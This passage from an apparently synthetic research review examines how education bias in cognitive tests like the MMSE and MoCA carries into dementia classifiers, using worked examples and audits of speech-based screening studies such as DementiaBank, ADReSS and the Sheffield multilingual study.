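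A much larger Swedish study, *Does prolonged education causally affect dementia risk* (Seblova, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), found no effect. It followed 1.3 million people through a reform that added a year of primary school between 1936 and 1949. The youngest were 79 by the end of follow-up, an age at which dementia is common. The reform multiplied the rate of dementia diagnoses by 1.01, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.04, which is consistent with a reduction of at most 2%.

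Both results could be right, because the reforms affected adult life differently. The Swedish reform hardly changed people's incomes. Barcellos and colleagues report that the British reform raised incomes and reduced strokes and heart attacks. Either change could protect the brain. Lövdén and colleagues add that a law gives students no advantage over classmates who must also stay in school longer. If schooling protects people partly by getting them better jobs than others, studies of such laws will underestimate how much an extra year helps one person.

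Other reforms mostly show no sign of a benefit. Karppinen, Kortelainen and colleagues, in *Education and Late-Life Cognitive Health*, pooled reforms to the school-leaving age from several European countries and found no detectable effect on MCI or dementia. They could rule out large effects but not small ones, and for most of their 38,715 participants they had to predict cognitive status from short tests and daily functioning. *Free is not enough* (2026) reports that Ireland's abolition of secondary school fees in 1967 gave people from poor families nearly one more year of school but did not improve their cognition in older age. Enrolment grew faster than schools could add teachers and buildings, so the quality of teaching may have fallen.

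The British evidence is disputed. Unisanté's *The Impact of Education on Dementia?*, a project summary from a Swiss health centre, reports that the 1972 law and an earlier one from 1947 had close to zero effect on cognition and dementia risk in England. But Barcellos and colleagues list a 2026 paper with almost the same title among studies that found benefits for cognition, so the summary may not match the final results.

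The Swedish study deserves the most weight on dementia because it is by far the most precise and followed people to the ages at which most cases occur. It suggests that one more year of school, without better prospects afterwards, does little to prevent a dementia diagnosis. But the Swedish pupils went from six years of school to seven, and the British and Irish reforms affected teenagers, so none of these studies can show what happens to people who never learned to read or who left school after two or three years. Limited schooling lowers these people's scores the most.

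## How a biased score becomes a biased classifier

Nobody can observe cognitive impairment directly, so a classifier's training labels for it always come from a measurement. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats such quantities as unobservable constructs, which researchers must link to observable data through a statistical model. If the measurement is biased against people with little schooling, the classifier can learn the same bias.

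A biased test score can bias a classifier in three ways. A developer can use the score as the label or as an input. The label can also be a diagnosis that a clinician based partly on the score, in which case the bias can be present even if the score is not in the training data.

### When the score is the label

In this invented example, 1,000 people have long schooling and 1,000 have short schooling, and impairment is equally common in both groups. The test detects 85% of impaired people in each group, but its specificity is 90% in the long-schooling group and 70% in the short-schooling group.

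| | Long schooling | Short schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Truly impaired people | 100 | 100 |
| Impaired people who fail the test | 85 | 85 |
| Unimpaired people who fail the test | 90 | 270 |
| Everyone who fails the test | 175 | 355 |
| True false positive rate | 10% | 30% |

Suppose a developer labels everyone who fails the test as impaired and trains a model that copies these labels perfectly. The model then flags 175 people with long schooling and 355 people with short schooling. Its false positive rates, measured against actual impairment, are 10% and 30%, the same as the test's.

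A fairness audit compares a model's errors between groups of people. If the auditor treats the test results as the truth, everyone the model flags counts as impaired and everyone it clears counts as unimpaired, so the audit finds no errors in either group. Checking the model on people kept out of the training data, as developers usually do, doesn't help, because those people's labels come from the same test. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a similar mistake in hiring, in which a company trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews from their CVs, then checks its fairness against other performance reviews.

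An audit against biased labels can also make a good model look bad. A model that flagged exactly the 100 truly impaired people in each group would make no mistakes. But an auditor who trusted the test would conclude that the model missed 90 of 175 impaired people with long schooling (51%) and 270 of 355 with short schooling (76%). *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) makes the general point that label errors in the test data make a fairness audit unreliable.

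Real models don't copy their labels perfectly. Let t be the share of people labelled impaired whom the model flags, f the share of people labelled unimpaired whom it flags, and e the share of truly unimpaired people whom the test labels impaired. If the model's mistakes depend only on the label, then:

true false positive rate = t × e + f × (1 − e)

If t and f are the same in both groups, the audit shows equal error rates, but the actual false positive rates differ by (t − f) × (30% − 10%).

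| Match between model and labels | False positive rates in the audit | True rate, long schooling | True rate, short schooling | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 80%, f = 20% | 20% in both groups | 26% | 38% | 12 points |
| t = 90%, f = 10% | 10% in both groups | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| t = 100%, f = 0% | 0% in both groups | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

As the model predicts the labels more accurately, fewer unimpaired people receive a false positive, but the gap between the groups widens. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) derives the general form of this relationship.

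The formula assumes that the model reproduces errors in the labels as readily as correct labels. It can do so only if its inputs contain information about schooling. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that label bias did the most harm in datasets where the other inputs predicted which group a person belonged to. In two datasets where they predicted it only weakly, even the maximum amount of label bias made no significant difference to fairness. Vocabulary and sentence length in speech probably reveal a good deal about schooling, so leaving years of school out of a speech model doesn't remove that information.

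### What an auditor can still work out

Auditors in criminal justice have a similar problem. Developers train tools to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but they can observe only arrests, and the police may arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) re-examined one such commercial tool, COMPAS. Measured against arrests, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Some of its defenders attributed this to a difference in reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues calculated what the gaps would be if the two groups reoffended at the same rate and some white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Under most assumptions about who those reoffenders were, the true gaps would be larger than the observed ones.

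Their method requires knowing only how many labels are wrong, not which ones. The same kind of reasoning works for the invented test. Suppose an auditor learns from a separate study that 100 people in each group are impaired. At most 100 of the 355 flagged people with short schooling can then be true positives, so the model has wrongly flagged at least 255 of the 900 unimpaired people, or 28%. If all 355 were unimpaired, the rate would be 39%, which is the highest it could be. For people with long schooling, the rate must be between 8% and 19%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the auditor can be sure, without re-examining anyone, that the false-positive rate is higher for people with short schooling.

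This depends on an unbiased estimate of how common impairment is in each group, which is hard to get for people with little schooling. If the separate study had used the same test, it would have counted 175 and 355 impaired people, and the problem would again have gone undetected.

### When the score is an input

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) separates label bias, an error in the outcome a model learns to predict, from feature bias, an error in its inputs. It considers label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning and feature bias much easier to correct. Suppose a Black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, but the Black defendant has more arrests. A model that uses arrests as an input will rate the Black defendant as riskier. If the labels are accurate, the developer can add race to the model, which then learns to give those arrests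 less weight.

Years of schooling can do the same for a test score. Suppose the labels in the invented example are now correct diagnoses and the model's only input is whether a person failed the test. Of the 530 people who failed, 170 are impaired, so the model gives each of them a 32% risk of impairment.

| People who fail the test | Number | Truly impaired | Estimated risk without schooling | Estimated risk with schooling |
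|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long schooling | 175 | 85 | 32% | 49% |
| Short schooling | 355 | 85 | 32% | 24% |

Without schooling as an input, the model overstates the risk for people with little schooling and understates it for the others. Adding schooling corrects both estimates, but the model still can't identify which of the 355 people are ill, because they all have the same test result.

A model given the full score can also apply a different cutoff in each group. In the next table, scores follow bell curves of equal width, centered so that the usual cutoff gives the error rates above.

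| Model | False positives, long schooling | False positives, short schooling | Missed cases, long schooling | Missed cases, short schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, one cutoff | 10% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Score and schooling, flags anyone with a risk of 13% or more | 10% | 17% | 15% | 27% |
| Score and schooling, cutoffs chosen to equalize false positives | 10% | 10% | 15% | 39% |

The 13% threshold keeps the error rates for people with long schooling the same in every row. Including schooling in the model greatly reduces false positives among healthy people with short schooling, but the model misses more of the ill people in that group. In this example, impairment lowers scores less after short schooling, so the test separates ill people from healthy ones less well, and correctly adjusting the scores for schooling can't make up for information the test didn't collect.

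The correction also needs training examples from people with little schooling. If nobody in the data has less than seven years of school, the model has to extrapolate what a score of 22 means for someone with three. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that when one group's inputs contain measurement errors, rules that force error rates to be equal generally lead to different cutoffs than accurate inputs would. Cutoffs tuned on people with eight years of school may therefore fail for people with three, whose scores probably contain larger errors.

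### Whether to give the model years of schooling

Adding schooling as an input improves a classifier's estimates when the labels are accurate, but can make them worse when the labels are biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when this happens. Under their rule, a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on all the model's other inputs, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse.

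In a plausible but invented example, the label is again the test result, and the model's input is whether a person describes a picture in simple language. Among impaired people, 80% use simple language, whether their schooling was long or short. Among unimpaired people, 20% of those with long schooling and 40% of those with short schooling do. For people with the same schooling and the same true condition, using simple language is unrelated to the test result.

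| People who speak simply | Number | Truly impaired | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long schooling | 260 | 31% | 33% |
| Short schooling | 440 | 18% | 40% |

Simple language is weaker evidence of illness in people with short schooling, because many of them speak that way when healthy. Yet they fail the test more often. A model given schooling as an input will therefore predict the test result well, but assign simple speakers with short schooling a 40% risk of illness, more than twice the true figure. A model without that input assigns every simple speaker a 37% risk. This is still much too high for those with short schooling, but on average it is closer to the true risk.

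The answer changes if short schooling goes with a much higher risk of dementia. If 20% of that group were impaired instead of 10%, a third of its simple speakers would be impaired, slightly more than in the other group. Among simple speakers, short schooling would then predict both an impaired label and actual impairment, and the rule would no longer favour leaving schooling out. A developer therefore has to judge how much of the education gap is real risk before deciding whether to include schooling, and can't determine this from the labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra inputs do no harm when the label's errors are random and unrelated to the inputs, but errors that depend on schooling don't meet that condition.

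Zanger-Tishler and colleagues take their medical example from commercial software that chose patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients, who tended to cost less because they had poorer access to care. Using a synthetic version of the data, the researchers trained one model on 150 inputs and another on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographic details and past costs. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

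### When the score helped to make the diagnosis

A clinician can correct a misleading test score. Suppose doctors examine everyone who fails the invented test and recognise half of the false positives in each group as healthy. Their diagnoses then wrongly label as impaired 5% of unimpaired people with long schooling and 15% of those with short schooling. Both rates have halved, but the second is still three times the first, and a model trained on these diagnoses will learn that difference. The doctors also never examine the 15 impaired people in each group who passed the test.

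According to its *Diagnostic Cohorts*, ADNI bases its diagnostic groups on the Clinical Dementia Rating, the MMSE, a test of memory for a short story and clinicians' judgement. A model trained on MMSE scores to predict these diagnoses partly learns the rule that produced them, so its accuracy will look better than it would against diagnoses made without the MMSE.

ADNI does adjust the story test for schooling. Under the study's original entry criteria, listed in *Working Group on Study Design*, a score is abnormal if it is 8 or less out of 25 for people with 16 or more years of school, 4 or less for 8 to 15 years, and 2 or less for 7 years or fewer. A score of 7 is therefore abnormal for someone with 16 years of school but not for someone with 15. According to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*, people in the unimpaired group must meet education-based cutoffs and have a Clinical Dementia Rating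 of zero.

The original criteria are cruder for the MMSE. They require a score of 24 to 30, though the project director may make exceptions for people with less than eight years of school. So a healthy person with nine years of school who scores 22 can't join the unimpaired group.

This rule hides the test's bias from any model that uses MMSE scores. If a study applied it to the invented groups, it would exclude the healthy people who failed the test, 90 with long schooling and 270 with short schooling. Everyone left who had failed would be ill. A model would learn that a low score always means impairment, and an audit on the same data would find no false positives in either group. Outside the study, the false positive rates would still be 10% for people with long schooling and 30% for people with short schooling.

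Newer data can have the same weakness. For *PROCESS-2*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 people in the United Kingdom, half of them healthy and half with MCI or dementia. Volunteers from research registries who already had a diagnosis also took the MoCA by video call, to support their classification. The researchers then converted the MoCA scores to MMSE scores, which probably still reflect any effect of schooling on the MoCA. The published data include each person's age, gender, diagnosis and, for 174 people, an MMSE score, but not their schooling, so other researchers can't check whether models trained on these recordings make more mistakes for people who left school early. Pahar and colleagues list one recent Chinese speech collection, CogPic, that does record education.

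### DementiaBank and the speech challenges

Much research on detecting dementia from speech uses recordings from one collection, DementiaBank's Pitt corpus. According to TalkBank, which hosts the corpus, the recordings come from a study of Alzheimer's disease at the University of Pittsburgh. In the most widely used task, people describe a drawing of a kitchen in which children are stealing cookies.

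Noorian, Pou-Prom and Rudzicz (2017) report in *On the importance of normative data in speech-based assessment* that the study admitted only people with at least seven years of education and a first MMSE score of at least 10. The training data for a model built on these recordings therefore includes no speech from people with fewer than seven years of education, healthy or ill. Doctors assigned people to the dementia or control group using medical histories and extensive neuropsychological and physical tests, so the diagnoses weren't based only on an MMSE cutoff. But neuropsychological tests can also be harder for people with little schooling.

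In DementiaBank, the dementia group averages 12.5 years of schooling and the control group 14.1, according to Noorian and colleagues. This difference by itself can explain almost none of the gap in MMSE scores. Each year of school adds an estimated 0.21 points in the OASIS-1 data, so 1.6 years accounts for about a third of a point.

The difference in schooling between the groups could matter more for what a model learns about speech. The features that best separated the two groups included word length, syllables per word and the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. Dementia can simplify a person's language, so these features may reflect disease, but they may also reflect schooling. Comparing groups with different schooling can't separate the two effects.

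Noorian and colleagues then added about 1,400 healthy speakers from a long-running survey of people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. The best result on a combined measure of accuracy rose from 80 to 93 out of 100. But these healthy speakers had all finished high school, and software had transcribed their recordings, whereas people had transcribed DementiaBank's. The model could have improved partly by learning to recognise high-school graduates or machine transcripts.

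Several public competitions named ADReSS have used recordings like these. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which used recordings of 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, matched for age and gender. Competitors had to classify each speaker and predict the speaker's MMSE score. The organisers' best model for the scores had a typical error of 5.2 points.

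In the second task, the score itself is the label. If a healthy person scores 22 because of poor schooling, a prediction of 29 reflects their health correctly but counts as an error in the competition. The training set can have included few such people, because its healthy speakers averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Models trained on it therefore learn little of the MMSE's bias against healthy people, but they also have almost no chance to learn that a healthy person can score in the low twenties.

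In *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021) again matched speakers with and without Alzheimer's disease for age and gender and asked competitors to predict MMSE scores. They also added a task of predicting which patients would decline, defined as losing at least five MMSE points in two years. This label should be less biased by schooling than a single score. If poor schooling lowers someone's score by four points at both visits, it doesn't affect the change between them. But the label may miss some decline in people with many years of schooling, who find the MMSE easy.

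In *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023), Luz, Haider and colleagues describe a competition to train models on English speech and test them on Greek. They again balanced the training data for age and gender, and wrote that they did not need to adjust for education because it "correlates with age and gender".

That reason isn't sufficient. If age and gender had a combined correlation of 0.5 with schooling, they would account for only a quarter of its variation. Matching on age and gender could still pair a 70-year-old woman with dementia and eight years of school with a healthy 70-year-old woman with 14. The organisers' argument would hold if schooling had no further link to diagnosis or speech among people of the same age and gender, but the causal graph in the previous section has arrows from education to both impairment and test scores. The organisers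 report balance checks only for age and gender, yet in their conclusion they list educational level among the imbalances that the matched data help to reduce.

### MMSE bands as measures of severity

Researchers also use the MMSE to group people by severity of illness. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, trained models on the 2021 competition data and sorted people by MMSE score into four groups: normal (27 to 30), MCI (21 to 26), moderate dementia (10 to 20) and severe dementia (below 10). They took these bands from British guidelines and did not adjust them for schooling. In the American household surveys of the early 1980s, adults with five to eight years of school had a median score of 26, so at least half of them would count as having MCI or worse.

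For their main classifier, Lima and colleagues used clinical diagnoses as labels and the bands only to break down the results. In a pilot study of 22 people in retirement homes, however, the labels came from MMSE scores. None of the 22 had a dementia diagnosis, and the researchers classed 14 as impaired using an MMSE cutoff of 26. Eight of the 22 spoke Spanish. When the classifier disagreed with a label in this group, the MMSE score could have been wrong, so the model's low specificity there (52.5%) is hard to interpret. Lima and colleagues compared the classifier's performance by sex and age, but not by schooling. They warn, though, that screening tests developed mainly with white English speakers may not work as well for people with other educational and cultural backgrounds.

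Newer papers continue the practice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LSEAD*, used a large language model to classify speech from the 2020 and 2021 competitions with 90% accuracy. To show that it could detect the disease early, they noted that many of the patients it identified had scores of 19 to 23, which they treat as mild impairment. *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same score bands to support a claim about early detection.

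People with the same score of 21 can be at different stages of illness. A retired professor who scores 21 has probably lost a great deal, while someone who left school at 13 may have scored only 25 before becoming ill. If a model detects the professor's illness but misses the other person's, grouping results by score band puts the success and the failure at the same stage, even though only the other person's illness was early.

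### A Mexican model that predicts test scores

In *Early Prediction of Alzheimer's and Related Dementias*, Kindo, Restar and Tran (2025) describe a model they built for a competition run for the US National Institutes of Health. Despite the title, the model predicts how many points a person will earn on a set of tests, rather than a diagnosis. The tests cover seven areas: orientation, immediate memory, delayed memory, attention, language, copying figures and executive function, which includes planning.

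The scores come from Mex-Cog, a study that tested some participants in the Mexican Health and Aging Study in 2016 and 2021. Kindo and colleagues used questionnaire answers from 2003 and 2012 as inputs, starting with 183 items about people's education, work, health, families and housing. The inputs included no brain scans or earlier test scores.

Schooling contributed far more to the model's predictions than any other input. Its importance, which measures that contribution, was 29.68, compared with 6.87 for age, the next highest. Having a more educated mother also predicted higher scores.

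Kindo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that education has a lasting influence on cognitive health. They may be partly right, but schooling would be an important predictor in the model whether it protected against dementia, raised lifelong ability or only made tasks such as arithmetic and copying easier. A health service that used low predicted scores to find people at risk of dementia would select many people mainly because they had little schooling.

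Kindo and colleagues also report that people with less education declined faster, which conflicts with the long-term studies that Lövdén and colleagues reviewed. One of their two measures of decline was the ratio of the 2021 score to the 2016 score, which makes the same loss in points look larger in someone who started lower. A 20-point loss is 10% of a starting score of 200 but 20% of a starting score of 100. Their other measure, the difference in points, avoids this problem but can still mislead if a point is harder to lose at one end of the scale than at the other.

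## Audits of classifiers that analyse speech

Speech classifiers learn from how people talk, which varies with schooling and language. Their results may therefore depend on both, even without MMSE and MoCA tasks such as copying a figure or counting down in sevens. Researchers have begun to audit these classifiers, mostly by age, sex and language, but have rarely compared people with different amounts of schooling.

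### From a recording to a result

A computer records a person answering questions or describing a picture aloud. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) describes the usual next steps: software transcribes the recording, a program turns the transcript into numbers, and a trained classifier uses those numbers to predict a diagnosis. The numbers are linguistic features, such as which words the person used and how varied they were. Many systems also use acoustic features from the recording, such as pauses, pitch and loudness. The result is either a class, such as healthy or impaired, or a predicted MMSE score.

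Some systems use large language models, either training them further on labelled transcripts or having them rate the speech. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rated picture descriptions on qualities such as how well the speaker picked out the important information. A conventional classifier that used Claude's ratings separated people with dementia from healthy people with 85% accuracy. Someone with little practice at describing pictures might get a poor rating for reasons unrelated to dementia.

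Transcription can also introduce bias. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, found that classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease more accurately from some automatic transcripts than from human ones, perhaps because the software's mistakes contain clues to the illness. A classifier that learns to treat such mistakes as a sign of disease could also flag healthy people whose accents the software transcribes badly.

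### The Sheffield study

*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 hours of speech recorded from 1,395 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers recorded it with CognoMemory (formerly CognoSpeak), a University of Sheffield online tool in which a virtual interviewer gives 14 spoken prompts. The tasks include talking about recent news and schooldays, naming animals, listing words that begin with P, describing pictures and reading aloud.

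The training data came from 974 people who spoke only English: 56 with dementia, 150 with MCI and 768 healthy. The researchers tested the classifiers on six other groups of healthy people. Two groups spoke only English, and the other four were multilingual and came from community centres in Sheffield and Bradford. For each group, they added four fifths of its members to the training data and tested the classifiers on the rest, repeating this until they had tested everyone.

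Pahar and colleagues report no significant difference in transcription errors between language groups with either of two transcription systems, NeMo and Whisper. The classifiers used transcripts from NeMo, which made about 39 errors per 100 words for healthy English-only speakers and between 37 and 43 for the multilingual groups. Whisper made 39 errors per 100 words for healthy English-only speakers and 60 for Somali speakers, a gap large enough that it could still affect a classifier that relies on Whisper.

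The classifications differed much more. These are the results for the most accurate classifiers, which were language models trained on the transcripts:

| Healthy group | People | Average age | Classed as MCI | Classed as dementia | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 25% | 12% | 37% |
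| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 10% | 25% | 35% |

Overall, the classifiers wrongly flagged 67 of 202 multilingual speakers (33.2%) and 29 of 219 English-only speakers (13.2%). The multilingual speakers' odds of a false positive were 3.25 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.3). Age is unlikely to explain the difference, because the multilingual groups were far younger than the older English-only group and still had higher false positive rates.

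The gap appeared in classifiers that analysed people's words, using either a language model or simpler linguistic features. Both types showed significant gaps on five prompts: recent news, schooldays, the two listing tasks and reading aloud. Across all 14 prompts, 12 of the 28 comparisons for these classifiers were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two.

Classifiers that used only acoustic features showed no significant gap between groups on any prompt, but their accuracy averaged only 67% across the six groups. Everyone tested was healthy, so the classifiers wrongly flagged about a third of people on average, including many English-only speakers.

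Pahar and colleagues also trained classifiers on DementiaBank's American recordings and tested them on the British groups. Accuracy was 0.70 for English-only speakers and 0.58 for multilingual speakers, so the false positive rates were 30% and 42%. The researchers describe this as a stronger bias, although the 12-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap above. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because DementiaBank supplied only one task, the kitchen picture. On that task, training on CognoMemory data produced a significant gap only in the language models, while training on DementiaBank produced one in all three types of classifier.

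Differences between recordings may explain some of the acoustic gap. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports almost 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of DementiaBank's picture descriptions. The recordings of ill and healthy people must therefore differ in something other than speech, such as background noise. A classifier that learned this difference could misjudge the multilingual speakers, some of whom made their recordings in community centres with noise or other people talking in the background.

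### Language, schooling and the missing patients

The study can't show how often the classifiers miss dementia in multilingual people. Its four multilingual groups included no one with an impairment, because the impaired people at the centres did not speak enough English to complete the tasks. A classifier that labelled everyone healthy would have had a perfect score in these groups. Pahar and colleagues also excluded people with insufficient English from PROCESS-2, the collection of recordings from the same platform, so it can't be used to measure how often dementia is missed in these people either.

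The study also doesn't report anyone's schooling or match the groups for it. A companion paper gives this information for 200 healthy people from the same four centres, probably mostly the same people. Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, found that they averaged 13.9 years of education. They also tested classifiers that sorted people into only two classes, healthy and impaired. The last three columns of this table give the false positive rates:

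| Group | Average years of education | Rated fluent or native in English | Acoustic features | Linguistic features | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Not reported | – | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| Somali | 13.7 | 48% | 16% | 55% | 49% |
| Chinese | 16.0 | 24% | 10% | 42% | 44% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 14.3 | 53% | 36% | 44% | 49% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 12.2 | 65% | 5% | 49% | 50% |

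Limited English does not explain the differences among the multilingual groups. The Chinese group had the smallest share of fluent speakers but the lowest false positive rates from the word-based classifiers in both papers. The South Asian group in Sheffield had the largest share of fluent speakers, yet the main study's classifiers flagged 35% of the group, most often for dementia.

Schooling fits the pattern better, since the Chinese group had the most schooling and the Sheffield South Asian group the least. But averages for four groups are weak evidence, and the groups also differed in age, culture, accent and first language. Without data on the English-only speakers' schooling, it is impossible to tell how much of the overall gap between 13.2% and 33.2% schooling could explain.

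The companion paper's acoustic classifier was 84% accurate overall, much better than the main study's, but it still flagged 36% of the South Asian group in Bradford, so acoustic features are not reliably fair either. The companion paper's word-based classifiers did worse than the main study's, flagging 42% to 55% of multilingual speakers. One possible reason is that the main study added multilingual speakers to its training data, which the companion paper doesn't describe doing. The papers also used different transcription software and numbers of classes.

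Some of the prompts were harder for multilingual speakers for reasons unrelated to memory. Somali has no P sound, and one participant who had to list words beginning with P answered with "book", "bravo", "bank", "bye" and "balloon" before reaching "pants". An earlier report on the project, *Developing a more equitable language‐based automated assessment of cognition* (Illingworth, Khan and colleagues, 2025), found that healthy Somali speakers scored significantly below English-only speakers on this task and on listing animals. In the companion paper, people with better English also listed more animals, but their English made little difference to how many supermarket items they listed.

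What people talk about may also affect how they are classified. Pahar and colleagues looked for the most distinctive words in answers about the news and schooldays. People with dementia often named places, while healthy people also named public figures such as prime ministers. Healthy South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A classifier that associated place names with dementia could wrongly flag healthy people who mention where they grew up, although the researchers did not test whether these words caused the false positives.

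### Errors in predicted MMSE scores

The Sheffield researchers also trained a model to predict MMSE scores. Its typical error was 2.39 points for multilingual speakers and 1.50 for English-only speakers. The measure they used is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − recorded score)²)

Squaring the errors removes their sign, so predicting 24 for someone who scored 27 counts the same as predicting 30. The larger error therefore doesn't show that the model underestimated multilingual speakers' scores.

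The recorded scores are also doubtful. Pahar and colleagues converted them from MoCA scores, and Illingworth and colleagues found that the MoCA's original cutoff flagged 47.5% of the healthy people from these centres. If answering in a second language lowered a healthy person's recorded score, a model that correctly classified them as healthy would appear to have made a large error.

The comparison includes few English-only speakers. Only five people in the younger group had scores, yet their error of 1.65 counts for half of the English-only average. The significance test compared errors across the 14 prompts, but the same people answered all of them, so it doesn't show how much the result might change with different people. Only 7 of the 174 people with scores in the main training group were healthy. The false positive rates are much stronger evidence of bias than these errors.

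### Audits that include education

The most direct audit by education is *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026). It tested two models on speech from 2,058 people, of whom about 80% spoke English, 17.5% Spanish and 2% Mandarin. The models had to classify each person as healthy, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease. For each group, the researchers averaged the percentages of people classified correctly in these three classes.

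On this measure, people with graduate degrees did worse than people with less education, scoring 46% with one model and 44% with the other. They also had higher false positive rates, whereas on the MMSE, long schooling usually leads to fewer false positives and possibly more missed cases.

The evidence on education is weak, however. The data lacked an education level for 35% of participants, so Haghbin and colleagues estimated it from age, gender and language. Such estimates put some people in the wrong education group, which can hide a real difference between groups. The researchers suggest that the models did poorly with graduates because the data included so few of them. The test set had 412 people, and if its mix of diagnoses matched the full data, only about 54 of them had MCI, spread over four education levels. The reported confidence intervals show how much results varied when the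 researchers retrained the models, but not how much they might vary with other participants.

The same audit found that the two models were less accurate for Spanish speakers (45% and 48%) than for English speakers (57% and 62%). Language is only one possible reason. More than 90% of the Spanish recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, which gives a model less information than a description in the speaker's own words. Transcription was also worse in Spanish, with 35 errors per 100 words compared with 13 in English.

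The Mandarin results cannot be used to measure fairness because every Mandarin speaker in the data had MCI. The models learned to classify nearly all Mandarin speech as MCI, so they appeared almost perfect for that group. They would probably have classified a healthy Mandarin speaker as having MCI too.

Other audits leave education out. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026) examined acoustic models trained on speech from 229 people in DementiaBank. The models separated impaired from healthy people less well among women (AUC 0.77) and people aged 65 or under (0.75) than among men and older people. Specificity differed by up to 18 percentage points between the sexes and 15 between the age groups.

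Gulzar and colleagues labelled speakers as impaired if they scored below 24 on the MMSE. The healthy speakers averaged about 29, as in the ADReSS data, so even a comparison by schooling would have shown little about healthy people with low scores.

Differences in schooling can also distort studies that aren't about bias. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques* notes that a 2016 study it covers did not match its groups for age and education. As with DementiaBank, a classifier trained on such groups may partly learn to recognise educated speech, and could then flag healthy people who left school early.

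Developers can also adjust the labels for people's background. In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, researchers trained a classifier to find people whose cognitive performance was well below the level expected for their demographic group. If that expected level accounts for schooling, a healthy person with little education is less likely to be mislabelled. The classifier might still flag them, because their speech could resemble that of ill people with more education.

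### Training in one language and testing in another

Classifiers are usually less accurate in languages that were not in their training data. In a competition they organised in 2023, Luz and colleagues trained their own model on English recordings and tested it on Greek ones. It was 74% accurate, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 79%. Its predicted MMSE scores were typically off by almost five points.

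More recent models have had similar problems. *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection* (Girish, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested models on recordings in English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek. When training and test data included all four languages, a speech model was 96% accurate and a text model 95%. When the models were trained on three languages and tested on the fourth, the speech model's accuracy fell to 66% and the text model's to 72%.

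Girish and colleagues then combined speech and text in a model that they trained not to rely on which language a person was speaking. During training, a second network predicted the language from the model's internal representation, and the researchers adjusted the model to make this harder. The best version was 87% accurate on a language that was not in its training data.

Differences in task and recording conditions also contributed to the fall in accuracy. The Spanish speakers read a set text, the English speakers described a picture, and the Greek recordings came from home-like surroundings, so the task, equipment and background noise changed along with the language. A model tested on familiar collections can benefit from quirks in the recordings that don't help it with a new collection, as the result from DementiaBank's silent segments suggests.

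Text-only models avoid differences in sound, but they also lose accuracy. For *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) trained a language model on transcripts in three languages and tested it on a fourth. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

| Test language | F1 when trained on that language | F1 when trained on the other three |
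|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 76% |
| Arabic | 82% | 71% |
| Hindi | 82% | 61% |
| Chinese | – | 96% |

The Arabic and Hindi transcripts are translations of DementiaBank's English transcripts of American speakers, so they don't show how a model would handle people who grew up speaking Arabic or Hindi. Those people might organise a description differently, hesitate in other places or have had much less schooling.

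The model's F1 score of 96% in Chinese comes from test data that contained only people with dementia. False positives were therefore impossible, and a model that called everyone impaired would have scored 100%. The score means that the model caught about 92% of the patients. It doesn't measure how many healthy Chinese speakers the model would flag, so it doesn't show that the model works well in Chinese. Similarly, the Sheffield study doesn't measure missed cases.

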